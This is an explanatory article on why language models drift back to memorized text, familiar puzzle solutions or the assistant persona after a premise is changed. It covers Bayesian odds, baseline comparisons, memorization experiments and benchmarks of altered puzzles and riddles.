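# How Language Models Return to Their Defaults After a Changed Premise

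## What a default is and how a changed premise can lose its hold

Return to default, or snap-back, occurs when a language model's output moves back toward what the model would have written without a premise supplied in its context. *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation* (Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was told to write all the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13. It left out 13 but later wrote 26, even though the instruction was still in its context.

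A premise shift is a change in the context that departs from what the model would otherwise assume or continue. It may be an altered line of a famous text, a well-known puzzle with one condition changed, or a character to play. The default is what the same model produces without the changed premise. Drift is any change in behavior as the context grows, whether toward the default or away from it.

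### How a model's own words become evidence

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), called the context, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). The context and the model's weights determine these probabilities. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same while people use the model. Someone who wants the model to follow an unusual premise without retraining it or editing its internals can therefore only change the context.

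To produce a longer text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. After a hundred steps, the context includes a hundred tokens from the model, which affect the next prediction along with the user's words. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but the model uses the text from both sides in the same calculation.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a model to think of an object and then asks it yes-or-no questions. Unless the model has written an object down, perhaps in hidden reasoning, it has not chosen one, and each answer only narrows the range of objects that fit. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. Mistakes can lead to more mistakes in the same way. Sinha,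 Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted wrong answers in models' earlier turns and found that the models then made more errors of their own, although models trained to reason before answering did not.

All of this is free generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier output. Under teacher forcing, the model reads a fixed continuation supplied by the experimenter, who records what it would have predicted at each step. The term comes from training, where a model learns to predict each word of a human text from the true words before it, never from its own guesses. Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers disagreed about whether this training makes free generation go progressively wrong. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fed models scrambled text and saw them recover, while *Why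 Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) presents evidence that errors do accumulate.

Teacher forcing isolates the prompt's effect because the text after the prompt is the same in every run. Free generation is closer to what users see, but it mixes the prompt's effect with that of the text the model has already generated. Some experiments combine the two methods. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses up to 50 prewritten assistant turns that all go against the user's instruction, and the model generates only the next turn.

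### Three defaults with different origins

"Default" can refer to three quite different things, which discussions of this subject often conflate. One is a memorized text, such as the alphabet or a national anthem, where a few words make the rest very probable. A model memorizes such text because it appears many times in pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict what follows in books, articles, code and forum threads. If someone changes a line of the anthem, the default is the original wording.

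A familiar solution pattern also comes from pretraining, but it is not a string. Take the puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them, and suppose that the boat now has room for all three. The answer is a single crossing. A model that returns to its default sends the farmer back and forth as in the classic version, perhaps in sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. A word-by-word comparison with a known text would miss this, so one has to check the solution itself. (The two kinds do overlap, since the stock answer to a very famous riddle may be a memorized text too.)

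The assistant persona is another default. After pretraining, a model has no settled voice and can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a forum. In post-training, developers train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights to reinforce the replies they want. Afterwards the model answers as that assistant unless the context calls for someone else. Post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current persona is. The same direction is present before post-training, when it favors human types such as consultants and coaches.

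*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats training and conversation as one process of updating. On this account, pretraining gives a distribution over personas, and post-training shifts that distribution by using each training example as evidence about what the assistant is like. The current conversation then shifts it again.

Experimental results for one default need not apply to another with a different origin. An altered anthem competes with the original wording, which the model learned in pretraining, while an instruction to speak as a pirate competes mostly with defaults learned in post-training.

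### Premise against default as a matter of odds

The idea of updating has a simple arithmetic that fits all three defaults. Suppose that the text so far is one of two kinds: text in which the premise holds, or text in which things go on as usual. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(premise | text) / P(default | text) = [P(premise) / P(default)] × [P(text | premise) / P(text | default)]

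The prior odds are how much more probability the model assigns to one kind than to the other before it processes the text in question. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that text is if the premise holds than if it does not.

Douglas and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the string "A-B-C-D-E-F-G-" and compared its scores for H and for I. With nothing in front of the string, the scores work out to odds of about 300 to 1 for H. Adding "The alphabet except H:" in front multiplied the odds for I by about 15, but the model still favored its default, H, by about 20 to 1.

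In an invented example with a longer text, the default starts ahead at 99 to 1, and each token that fits the premise multiplies the odds for the premise by 1.5. If every token fits, the odds change as follows.

| Premise-consistent tokens | Odds for the premise (above 1, it leads) | Probability of the premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 12 | 1.31 | 57% |
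| 20 | 33.6 | 97% |

The premise becomes more probable than the default at the twelfth token. The first six tokens raise its probability by 9 percentage points and the next six raise it by 47, so the change looks abrupt even though every token has equal weight.

Tokens that fit the default lower the premise's odds. If each one divides the odds by 1.5, a single such token right after the twelfth token puts the default back in front, and three bring the premise down to 28%. Default-like tokens are then also more likely to come next, because the model draws each token according to the current odds. A run of premise-like tokens has the opposite effect. The same rule can therefore produce either a return to the default or a runaway departure from it, even from the same starting point.

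The factor of 1.5 arises if 60% of tokens are premise-like when the premise holds and 40% when it does not. If the model generates freely after the twelfth token, when the premise is at 57%, about 57 runs in 100 eventually settle on the premise and 43 on the default. If it generates freely from the beginning, with no premise-consistent text supplied, 99 runs in 100 end at the default. The twelve tokens in the table made such a difference because they were supplied, and the model would seldom have written them itself.

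When an ideal Bayesian predictor generates text freely, the probability it assigns to the premise goes to one extreme or the other in individual runs. Averaged over many runs, however, that probability stays where it was when free generation began, because the predictor's own samples contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A model could therefore return to its default in many runs without any systematic drift toward it. Evidence of such drift would be more returns than the starting probability implies.

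*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found that actual models sometimes violate the martingale property on simple synthetic data. With coin-flip sequences, most of the models tested roughly satisfied it over short stretches of generated text but violated it more often over longer ones. With other kinds of data, there were violations over short stretches too. These violations are compatible with a pull toward defaults, but they do not show that one exists.

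Evidence also seems to count for less as it piles up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the odds formula to predict how many examples it takes to move a model into a new persona, and they discount later examples:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, N the number of examples, γ the weight of the evidence and α the discount. With α at zero, the formula gives the plain count in the table. With α at 0.5 and the other invented numbers unchanged, the premise needs 129 tokens to outweigh the default instead of 12. A close fit to such a curve would still not establish the mechanism. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) is about this problem, specifically whether a model infers the structure behind its context or copies recent tokens.

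### Baseline runs and KL divergence

To tell whether a model has returned to its default, we need to know what it would have done by default at that point. We can find out with a baseline run, which gives the same model the same inputs without the premise or persona. The GPT-2 scores for the bare string of letters come from a baseline run of one token.

The usual measure of the gap between two runs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the next-token distribution with the premise and Q the distribution in the baseline run, then

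D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum goes over all tokens x. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose that the premise run gives 80% to an altered word and 20% to the original, and that the baseline gives 20% and 80%. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.83. If the premise run later gives 30% and 70% against the same baseline, the divergence has fallen to 0.03 and the premise has nearly stopped mattering. Comparing the runs token by token requires teacher forcing, because two free runs soon contain different texts, and the divergence then reflects those texts as well as the premise.

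Douglas and colleagues use the same comparison to define a "strong prior". A stretch of text induces one if the model's predictions are nearly the same with and without the task description. They prefer total variation distance to KL divergence because very improbable tokens can greatly change the KL divergence. Neither measure is informative where the premise and the default agree. For example, a model told to skip the letter H should write A, B and C just as it would without the instruction, so a gap of zero there doesn't show that it has returned to its default.

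### Three views of what happens next

One view is that patterns learned in training pull the model's output back toward the default, even while the premise is still in the context. A second is that the premise gradually loses influence on the prediction as other text accumulates, without any pull toward the default. A third is that accumulated context, including the model's own output, moves models further from their defaults the longer they run.

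These views differ on two questions. The first is whether anything pulls the model back to its default beyond the odds at which it started. The second is whether a disposition trained into the weights outlasts one that exists only in the context. People who believe in a pull answer yes to both. People who favor dilution see no pull but still expect trained dispositions to last longer, because added text dilutes the premise without changing the weights. If context carries models away from their defaults, even the trained assistant persona should give way in a long enough conversation.

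## The case for a pull: memorized text that survives small changes

If anything pulls a model's output back to its default, the effect should be easiest to find in memorized text. There, the default is one specific string, the model predicts each word of it with great confidence, and it is easy to check whether the output has returned to it.

### Stories that keep their old endings

In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) took five-sentence stories, replaced the second sentence and had models rewrite the last three with as few edits as possible. In one story, Rob plays soccer for his school, trips over another player, apologizes and plays the best game of his life. In the new second sentence, Rob is learning the guitar instead. A version of GPT-2 trained on human rewrites made Rob trip over the guitar, apologize and play "the best song of his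 life".

Crowdworkers rated the endings from 1 to 3. This model scored 2.62 for keeping to the original plot, slightly higher than the human rewriters (2.55), but only 1.82 for respecting the changed sentence, compared with 2.52 for humans.

Newer models can fail in the same way. Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, used Qin's collection to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta released in 2024. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples.) In one test story, Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates. In the changed sentence, her plane crashes over the ocean and everyone on board dies. The fine-tuned model included the crash and then repeated the original ending word for word, including the shopping, the historical sites and Kimmy's excitement.

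The model could have copied this from the original ending, which was in the prompt, although it looks like a return to a default. Fine-tuning had also rewarded copying, because the people who wrote the new endings made as few edits as possible and kept most of the original words. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model wrote that the passengers never made it to Paris. Over the whole test set, fine-tuning lowered the model's average rating for logic from 2.74 to 2.32 out of 3 and made its endings share many more words with the human rewrites.

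Qin and colleagues also tested models that received only the opening sentence and the changed one. The best of these scored 1.79 for keeping to the original plot and 2.07 for respecting the change. Without the old ending, the models mostly failed to keep to the original plot and followed the new premise somewhat better. Story rewriting shows that text in the context can outweigh a premise, but it provides little evidence about memory.

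### Damaged prompts

A test of recall needs text that the model has learned but that isn't in the prompt. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, found 442 such passages, each 100 tokens long, for GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model from 2021. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduces the other 50 exactly if it always picks the most probable next token. The researchers replaced tokens in the first half with random ones, one at a time, and measured how much of the continuation still matched.

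Sometimes a single replacement changed most of the model's continuation. In a newsletter notice from *Time* magazine, replacing "email" with a random token meant that 45 of the 50 tokens that had matched no longer did, although the word came about 20 tokens before the model began generating. Replacing distinctive words like this had the largest effect. The researchers also found an attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) that focuses on the rarest tokens in a passage, and they suggest that the model may use rare words to look up passages. On average, though, a replacement disturbed memorized passages less than other passages, as one would expect if memorized text exerts a pull.

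Exact match understates the evidence for a pull because it counts tokens only up to the first mismatch. A continuation that departs from the memorized text once and then returns to it gets the same score as one that never returns. In one of the paper's examples, a sign-up notice from *The Nation*, the memorized continuation starts with "three actions in your inbox every week". After the replacement, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then continued exactly as memorized, thanking the reader for signing up and offering a subscription for $2 a month. Exact match gives this continuation a zero because the mismatch comes at the start. The model may have copied the words about the inbox from earlier in the prompt, but the thanks and the offer don't appear there and probably came from memory.

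In other examples, the text did not return to the memorized version. The *Time* notice turned into a description of the newsletter, and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball switched to Yamaha. Stoehr and colleagues did not count returns, so we know that returns happen but not how often.

A random token is also a weak example of a changed premise. Someone who finds a stray "03" in a notice takes it for a typo and expects the notice to continue as usual, and a good predictor of text should also predict the usual continuation. A better test would replace "week" with "day" and check whether the continuation fits a daily newsletter.

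In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied what triggers recall. They continued training two copies of a model, mixing new passages into the data for only one of them. That copy learned to recite many of the passages. The other copy, which had never seen them, still correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens. The researchers also overwrote the first copy's internal states at individual prompt tokens with states from unrelated text. Some recited tokens changed, but others depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one.

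A model that recites a passage therefore recalls some of the words and fills in the rest as it would in any text. This affects the case for a pull, because some of the words that reappear after a change would have appeared even if the model had not memorized the passage.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues also supports the idea. They used three methods to alter GPT-Neo so that it would no longer recite particular passages when given particular prompts, then tried about a thousand variants of each prompt. With two of the methods, the original prompts still recovered 22% of the passages in full, and the best variants recovered 56%. Many different contexts can evidently lead into the same memorized text. However, the 56% figure takes the best result from about a thousand attempts per prompt, and some variants contained up to 20 tokens of the text the model was supposed to have lost,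 so it doesn't measure the effect of a typical change.

### A whole book from its first words

The most impressive case of stable recall comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). Prompted with the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D", Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The copy scored 0.992 on a word-by-word comparison with the book, where 1 means identical.

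The program generated 50 tokens at a time and kept only the latest 3,000 or so in the context. The opening words soon dropped out, leaving only the model's own output and the chapter headings that the program inserted.

The model occasionally skipped a line and continued correctly with the next one. If each slip had led it further from the book, the copy could not have stayed so close for about 100,000 tokens.

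Some apparent slips occurred where the model was following its default and the researchers' reference copy was a different edition. Hagrid's line about taking Sirius his bike back looked like an invention until the researchers traced it to editions printed before 2004. Spellings such as "Mommy" for "Mummy" probably come from the American edition.

Cooper and colleagues used beam search, which made it easier for the model to keep reproducing the book's text. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations (eight in this case) and picks the one with the highest overall probability, whereas ordinary random sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. The book has about 2,100 stretches of 50 tokens. Even if random sampling reproduced each of them with a probability of 99%, it would slip about 20 times over the whole book, and the chance of no slips would be below one in a billion. We want to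 know whether the model would return to the text after such slips, but beam search mostly prevents them.

Chapter headings also helped by marking the model's place in the book. The model tended to end the text at the end of a chapter, so the program replaced the end marker with the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE". When the program miscounted and inserted the wrong heading, the model could start repeating parts of chapters it had already written. Recent cues, even a few wrong words, can therefore determine which passage of a memorized book the model produces next.

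*Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. Cooper and colleagues found little or no memorization of most of the 200 books they examined. With the same program, the model reproduced the first 68% of "The Case for Reparations", an essay by Ta-Nehisi Coates, from its opening sentence. But given the first paragraph of *Sandman Slim*, a novel it had hardly memorized, it wrote a passage of its own and then looped back to that paragraph.

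Most importantly, they did not change any premise. Their experiment shows that a model can follow a memorized text for a very long stretch, but not that it would return to that text after a change. To test that, one could rename a character or reverse an event halfway through the book, keep the change in the context, and see how long the model's continuation stays consistent with it.

### Memory without a pull

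Recall can be much more fragile than this. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on web text mixed with excerpts from old books. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, filled the whole context, and appeared between 1 and 128 times during training. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt that had appeared 128 times, the largest model (8 billion parameters) reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without a mistake in 248 of 500 cases.

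Recall dropped sharply when the researchers took the prompt from slightly further into the excerpt, and longer prompts made up for only part of the loss. The models seemed to rely on the first few tokens of the training context to recall the passage, and when this failed they often repeated text.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books before training, so that the target passage always came late in the context. They then gave the model 500 tokens of that passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. The table shows the results for the largest model.

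| Times seen in training | Overlap, passage at the start | Overlap, passage 4,000 tokens in | Perplexity, passage at the start | Perplexity, passage 4,000 tokens in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 16.1 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 3.6 |

The overlap score is based on the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. Because gaps are allowed, the score would detect a continuation that strayed and later came back, which exact match cannot do. For the passages that came late in the context, the score stays at the level of unrelated text even after 128 repetitions.

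The model had still learned something about these passages. Under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding text, its perplexity on the late passages fell from 82 to 3.6. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The model could therefore predict the next token fairly well from the correct text, but it could not stay on the passage when it continued from its own output.

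Passages at the start that the model had seen eight times also had low perplexity, but the model did not recall them. In these experiments, free recall appeared only when the model was almost certain of every token, and weaker memories did not visibly pull its output back to the memorized text.

Llama's performance on *Harry Potter* does not seem to depend on a fixed starting point, since the context began at a new place in the book after every step. This is probably because copies and quotations of a popular book start in many places in the training data, while Xu and colleagues always cut their excerpts at the same point. Llama is also much larger. If the varied starting points are the reason, results for very famous texts will overstate the pull of memorized text in general.

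### Basins that shrink as the training set grows

The theory of associative memory makes the idea of a pull precise. An associative memory is a network that stores patterns. When it starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it settles back into the original. The damaged copies that lead back to a pattern make up its basin of attraction.

In a simple version, each unit has the value +1 or −1 and repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others:

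sᵢ = sign(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ)

A stored pattern is stable if every sum has the correct sign. The further the sums are from zero, the more units can be wrong before any others flip, so larger margins make wider basins. Training the network to predict each unit from the rest increases these margins. But the network has a limited number of weights, and the basins shrink as it stores more patterns.

*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in text-diffusion models. These start from random tokens and revise all of them over many steps, whereas the models discussed so far write from left to right and cannot change earlier words. Pham and colleagues replaced some of the tokens in a text with random ones and measured how many the model restored.

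Models trained on a small set of texts restored those texts perfectly but failed on new ones. As the training set grew, models restored training texts less accurately and new texts more accurately, until they did equally well on both. Larger models needed more data to reach that point. When a well-trained model did not restore the original word, it usually chose another that made sense.

With enough data, these models no longer favored their training texts over other plausible texts. They still repaired nonsense, but they would be unlikely to revert a changed word that fits its surroundings. This counts against a general pull toward everything in the training data. It does not rule out a pull toward an anthem or a famous speech, because Pham and colleagues varied the size of the training set but not how often each text appeared in it. They also point out that restoring a damaged text is different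 from producing it from scratch, and that a model could recover an unseen text well by predicting it correctly, without any basin.

### Strong priors and how to counter them

Douglas and colleagues, whose counting and alphabet examples appeared earlier, explain returns to memorized text without appealing to basins. They treat a language model as a mixture of several processes that might have produced the text so far. One process follows the instructions at the top of the context, and another continues the last few words in the usual way. If the usual continuation is likely enough to begin with, the model produces it even though the instruction still has some influence. This doesn't require any tendency to correct departures from the memorized text. Larger models are sometimes more prone to such errors than smaller ones, perhaps because they have learned the usual continuations better.

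The account also suggests a remedy, which Douglas and colleagues call context extrapolation. The idea is to measure how the instruction changes the model's predictions and then to exaggerate that change. One runs the model on the full prompt and again on a weakened version, in which the instruction is missing or less forceful, and scores each possible next token x as follows:

score(x) = log P(x | full prompt) + α [log P(x | full prompt) − log P(x | weakened prompt)]

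The number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. With α at zero, the model behaves as usual.

In the GPT-2 example, the instruction to leave out H multiplied the odds for I by about 15 but left H ahead by 20 to 1. With the bare string of letters as the weakened prompt, setting α to 1 multiplies the odds for I by 15 again, which cuts H's lead to 4 to 3. Setting α to 2 puts I ahead by about 11 to 1.

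Douglas and colleagues tried the method on four tasks with eleven models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2. It improved the results in 41 of the 44 combinations, and the proportion of tasks completed rose by a median of 40%. The method requires no retraining, but it needs access to the model's probabilities and a second run for every token.

An α that is too large can also promote nonsense. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of an irrelevant token from one in a million to one in ten thousand. With α at 2, that token would get the same score as a token that had probability 1 with or without the instruction.

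The method can only amplify an influence that is still there, so its success suggests that the premise usually still affected the predictions when the model returned to its default. The extrapolation would help whether the default had started out much more probable than the alternative or the premise had faded without disappearing.

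## The case for a pull: familiar puzzles with an altered premise

Researchers alter one condition of a well-known puzzle so that the old answer becomes wrong, then count how often models still give it. This is a more meaningful change than altering a word in a memorized passage, which often looks like a misprint.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair. Rabbits take a month to mature, and each mature pair then produces a new pair every month. The number of pairs in any month is therefore the sum of the previous two months' numbers: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month.

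*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle by making the rabbits permanently infertile, so one pair stays one pair. A model that answered without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before its answer, dismissed the literal reading as trivial. It took "permanently infertile" to mean "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. That change restores the original puzzle, in which newborn rabbits are temporarily infertile.

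### How often the old answer comes back

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a test made up of short Chinese problems, mostly at elementary-school level. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs based on images. The two problems in each pair differ slightly in wording but need completely different solutions. For example, two cars that set out toward each other from cities 300 km apart will meet, but they never will if they drive away from each other.

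The researchers ran 23 language models on the text problems, five times each. Accuracy was on average 52 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the original ones. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did best on the altered problems, but its accuracy dropped from 86% to 30%. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, dropped from 86% to 23%.

A model can get an altered puzzle wrong without giving the original puzzle's answer, so accuracy alone does not measure how often models return to the default. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, slightly changed 97 well-known puzzles to make each answer obvious and checked the models' solutions by hand. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both change to the third color. They can never all end up the same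 color, though proving it takes some thought. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

All ten models did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. The drop ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's o3 (88% to 74%) to 62 points for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (79% to 18%). For eight of the models, the annotators also looked for material from the original puzzle. In 22 of o1's 97 solutions, they found almost exactly the original solution with a wrong final answer. o1 got 39 of the easy puzzles wrong, so more than half of its errors were clear returns to the default. Across the eight models, the proportion of errors that were clear returns ranged from 28% to 60%.

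The annotators also found traces of the familiar solutions in some correct answers, which a score based only on final answers would miss. For the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it adapted the proof for the hard version and never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzle, so the familiar wording was causing some of the errors. But o1 improved by only 9 points (50% to 59%) and GPT-4o by 19 (33% to 52%). These gains are smaller than one might expect given how many solutions were copied, perhaps because the rewritten puzzles keep the originals' structure.

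Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar drop when they tested eleven models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The strongest solved nearly all of the originals, but on the variants o3 had the best score, 60%, and GPT-4o scored 30%. The five small open models scored between 22% and 50%.

### Riddles with the trick removed

The scores above are from 2025, and most of the models tested have since been replaced. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *The Riddle Riddle* and compared them with people. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the version without the trick, they catch four fish, and the answer is that there are four people.

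Nine models answered each question ten times without extended reasoning, and 100 people answered six questions each. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the plain versions, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the plain versions right. The models used trick-seeking reasoning in 82.7% of their answers to real riddles and 49.7% of their answers to plain versions. People used it in 63.3% and 11.6% of theirs, respectively.

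The averages hide large differences between models. The last column below gives estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between riddles.

| Model | Real riddles correct | Plain versions correct | Trick-seeking on plain versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74% | 51% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 36% |
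| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 46% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 78% |

The scoring was lenient, since an answer with an unnecessary trick counted as correct if it worked. In one plain version, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Monday. A model could say that Sunday was the name of his horse and still be marked correct, as long as the horse left on a Monday.

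To test whether memory played a part, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each real riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model recited a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to get the plain version right, as one would expect if memorized riddles pull answers toward the old solution. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Claude scored lowest on the plain versions and Gemini scored highest. A model can therefore have memorized a riddle without returning to its old solution.

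Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest models in any of these experiments. We can't tell from their results how models released in the second half of 2026 would do, or how these three would do with extended reasoning.

### Where in the answer the return happens

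When a model states the new premise, works with it and then abandons it, that is better evidence of a pull than when a model misreads the question. A model that misreads the question may just have started with strong odds in favor of the familiar version. A model that abandons the premise after using it has returned to the default despite evidence for the premise in its own output.

One of Yan and colleagues' examples looks like misreading. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water drifts downstream for 8 hours in a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long it takes to get back. A drifting boat moves with the current, so it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km. It returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, which takes 2 hours. But o1 calculated as if the boat had sailed downstream, covering 144 km at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h, and answered 12 hours. In the part of its reasoning that OpenAI displays, o1 restated the problem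 without mentioning the drifting. Using the word "floating" instead did not help, but o1 detected the change when the question used both words.

The infertile rabbits are a case of the other kind, and Jang and colleagues tried to measure how common it is. They used a second model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of a model's working reflected the changed condition. On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, passed this check in 96% of its attempts with reasoning switched on, but only 38% of the passing attempts reached the right answer. With reasoning switched off, it passed in 84% of attempts, and 74% of those reached the right answer. Reasoning apparently made this model more likely to register the change but less likely to stick to it.

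However, the check was lenient, because the working only had to resemble some step of the correct solution. The effect also varied by model. Reasoning lowered the same score from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but barely changed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the experiments by Malek and Mukhopadhyay, reasoning models generally did better than the others. So longer reasoning does not generally make models more likely to return to the default.

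To follow the return through the working, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered problem. They converted the texts into vectors and used the angle between two vectors as a measure of similarity. From this they computed a contamination ratio:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

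Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell steeply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their working also moved closer to the original solution as it went on. Selection partly explains this second result, because the text of any attempt that ended at the old answer must have moved toward it at some point.

Another experiment avoids this problem by interrupting every attempt. The researchers stopped Qwen3-32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer immediately. They used 34 altered problems based on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, along with the originals.

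| Limit on reasoning | Altered problems correct | Original problems correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 51% | 29% |
| 6,000 tokens | 40% | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36% | 57% |
| No limit | 30% | 73% |

As the model reasoned longer, it solved more of the original problems and fewer of the altered ones. If only the starting odds mattered, we would not expect accuracy on the altered problems to fall steadily with more reasoning. The decline looks like a drift toward the familiar solution, although the figures count all errors, not just returns to the old answer. OpenAI's o4-mini showed no such decline and did better on the altered problems with medium or high reasoning effort than with low.

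Errors in the answer key may also make long reasoning look worse than it is, if there are many of them. In a sample problem from a companion set, the task is to solve (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives x = 3 and x = −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that checks its work and rejects −1 is marked wrong.

A model can return to the original answer even after finding the right one. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns mathematics problems around so that the original answer becomes a given and one of the original numbers becomes the unknown. In one case the original answer was 20 and the new one was −1. A model correctly worked out that 100 − 101 = −1. It then objected that a number of feet cannot be negative, wrote "100-|-1|=20" and answered 20. It reached 20 only through false arithmetic, since 100 − |−1| is 99.

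Zhao and colleagues call this answer anchoring and suggest that it comes from memory of the original problem. But a reversed problem states the original answer as one of its conditions, so the model could have taken the 20 from the prompt. The rewritten stories that kept their old endings are weak evidence about memory for the same reason.

Answer anchoring was also rare. Across 20 open-weight models and eight sets of problems, between 0.2% and 5.7% of answers matched the original answer. The 5.7% comes from a crude version that left the original question in the prompt beside the new one, so models may have answered the wrong question. The figure was 1.4% for properly rewritten grade-school problems and 1.8% for a set in which the question stayed the same and only details such as the numbers changed. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the answers to grade-school problems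 are often small whole numbers.

### The typing-error objection

Someone who enters a famous puzzle with one odd word may have mistyped it and may well want the usual answer, which a helpful assistant might give. Models that return to the old answer could be treating the change as a typo.

Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often put an unusual condition down to a typo or a translation mistake. Some altered puzzles are easy to read that way. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The intended answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. One explained that it read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people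 would do the same, because it makes little sense to pick the clockwise direction randomly.

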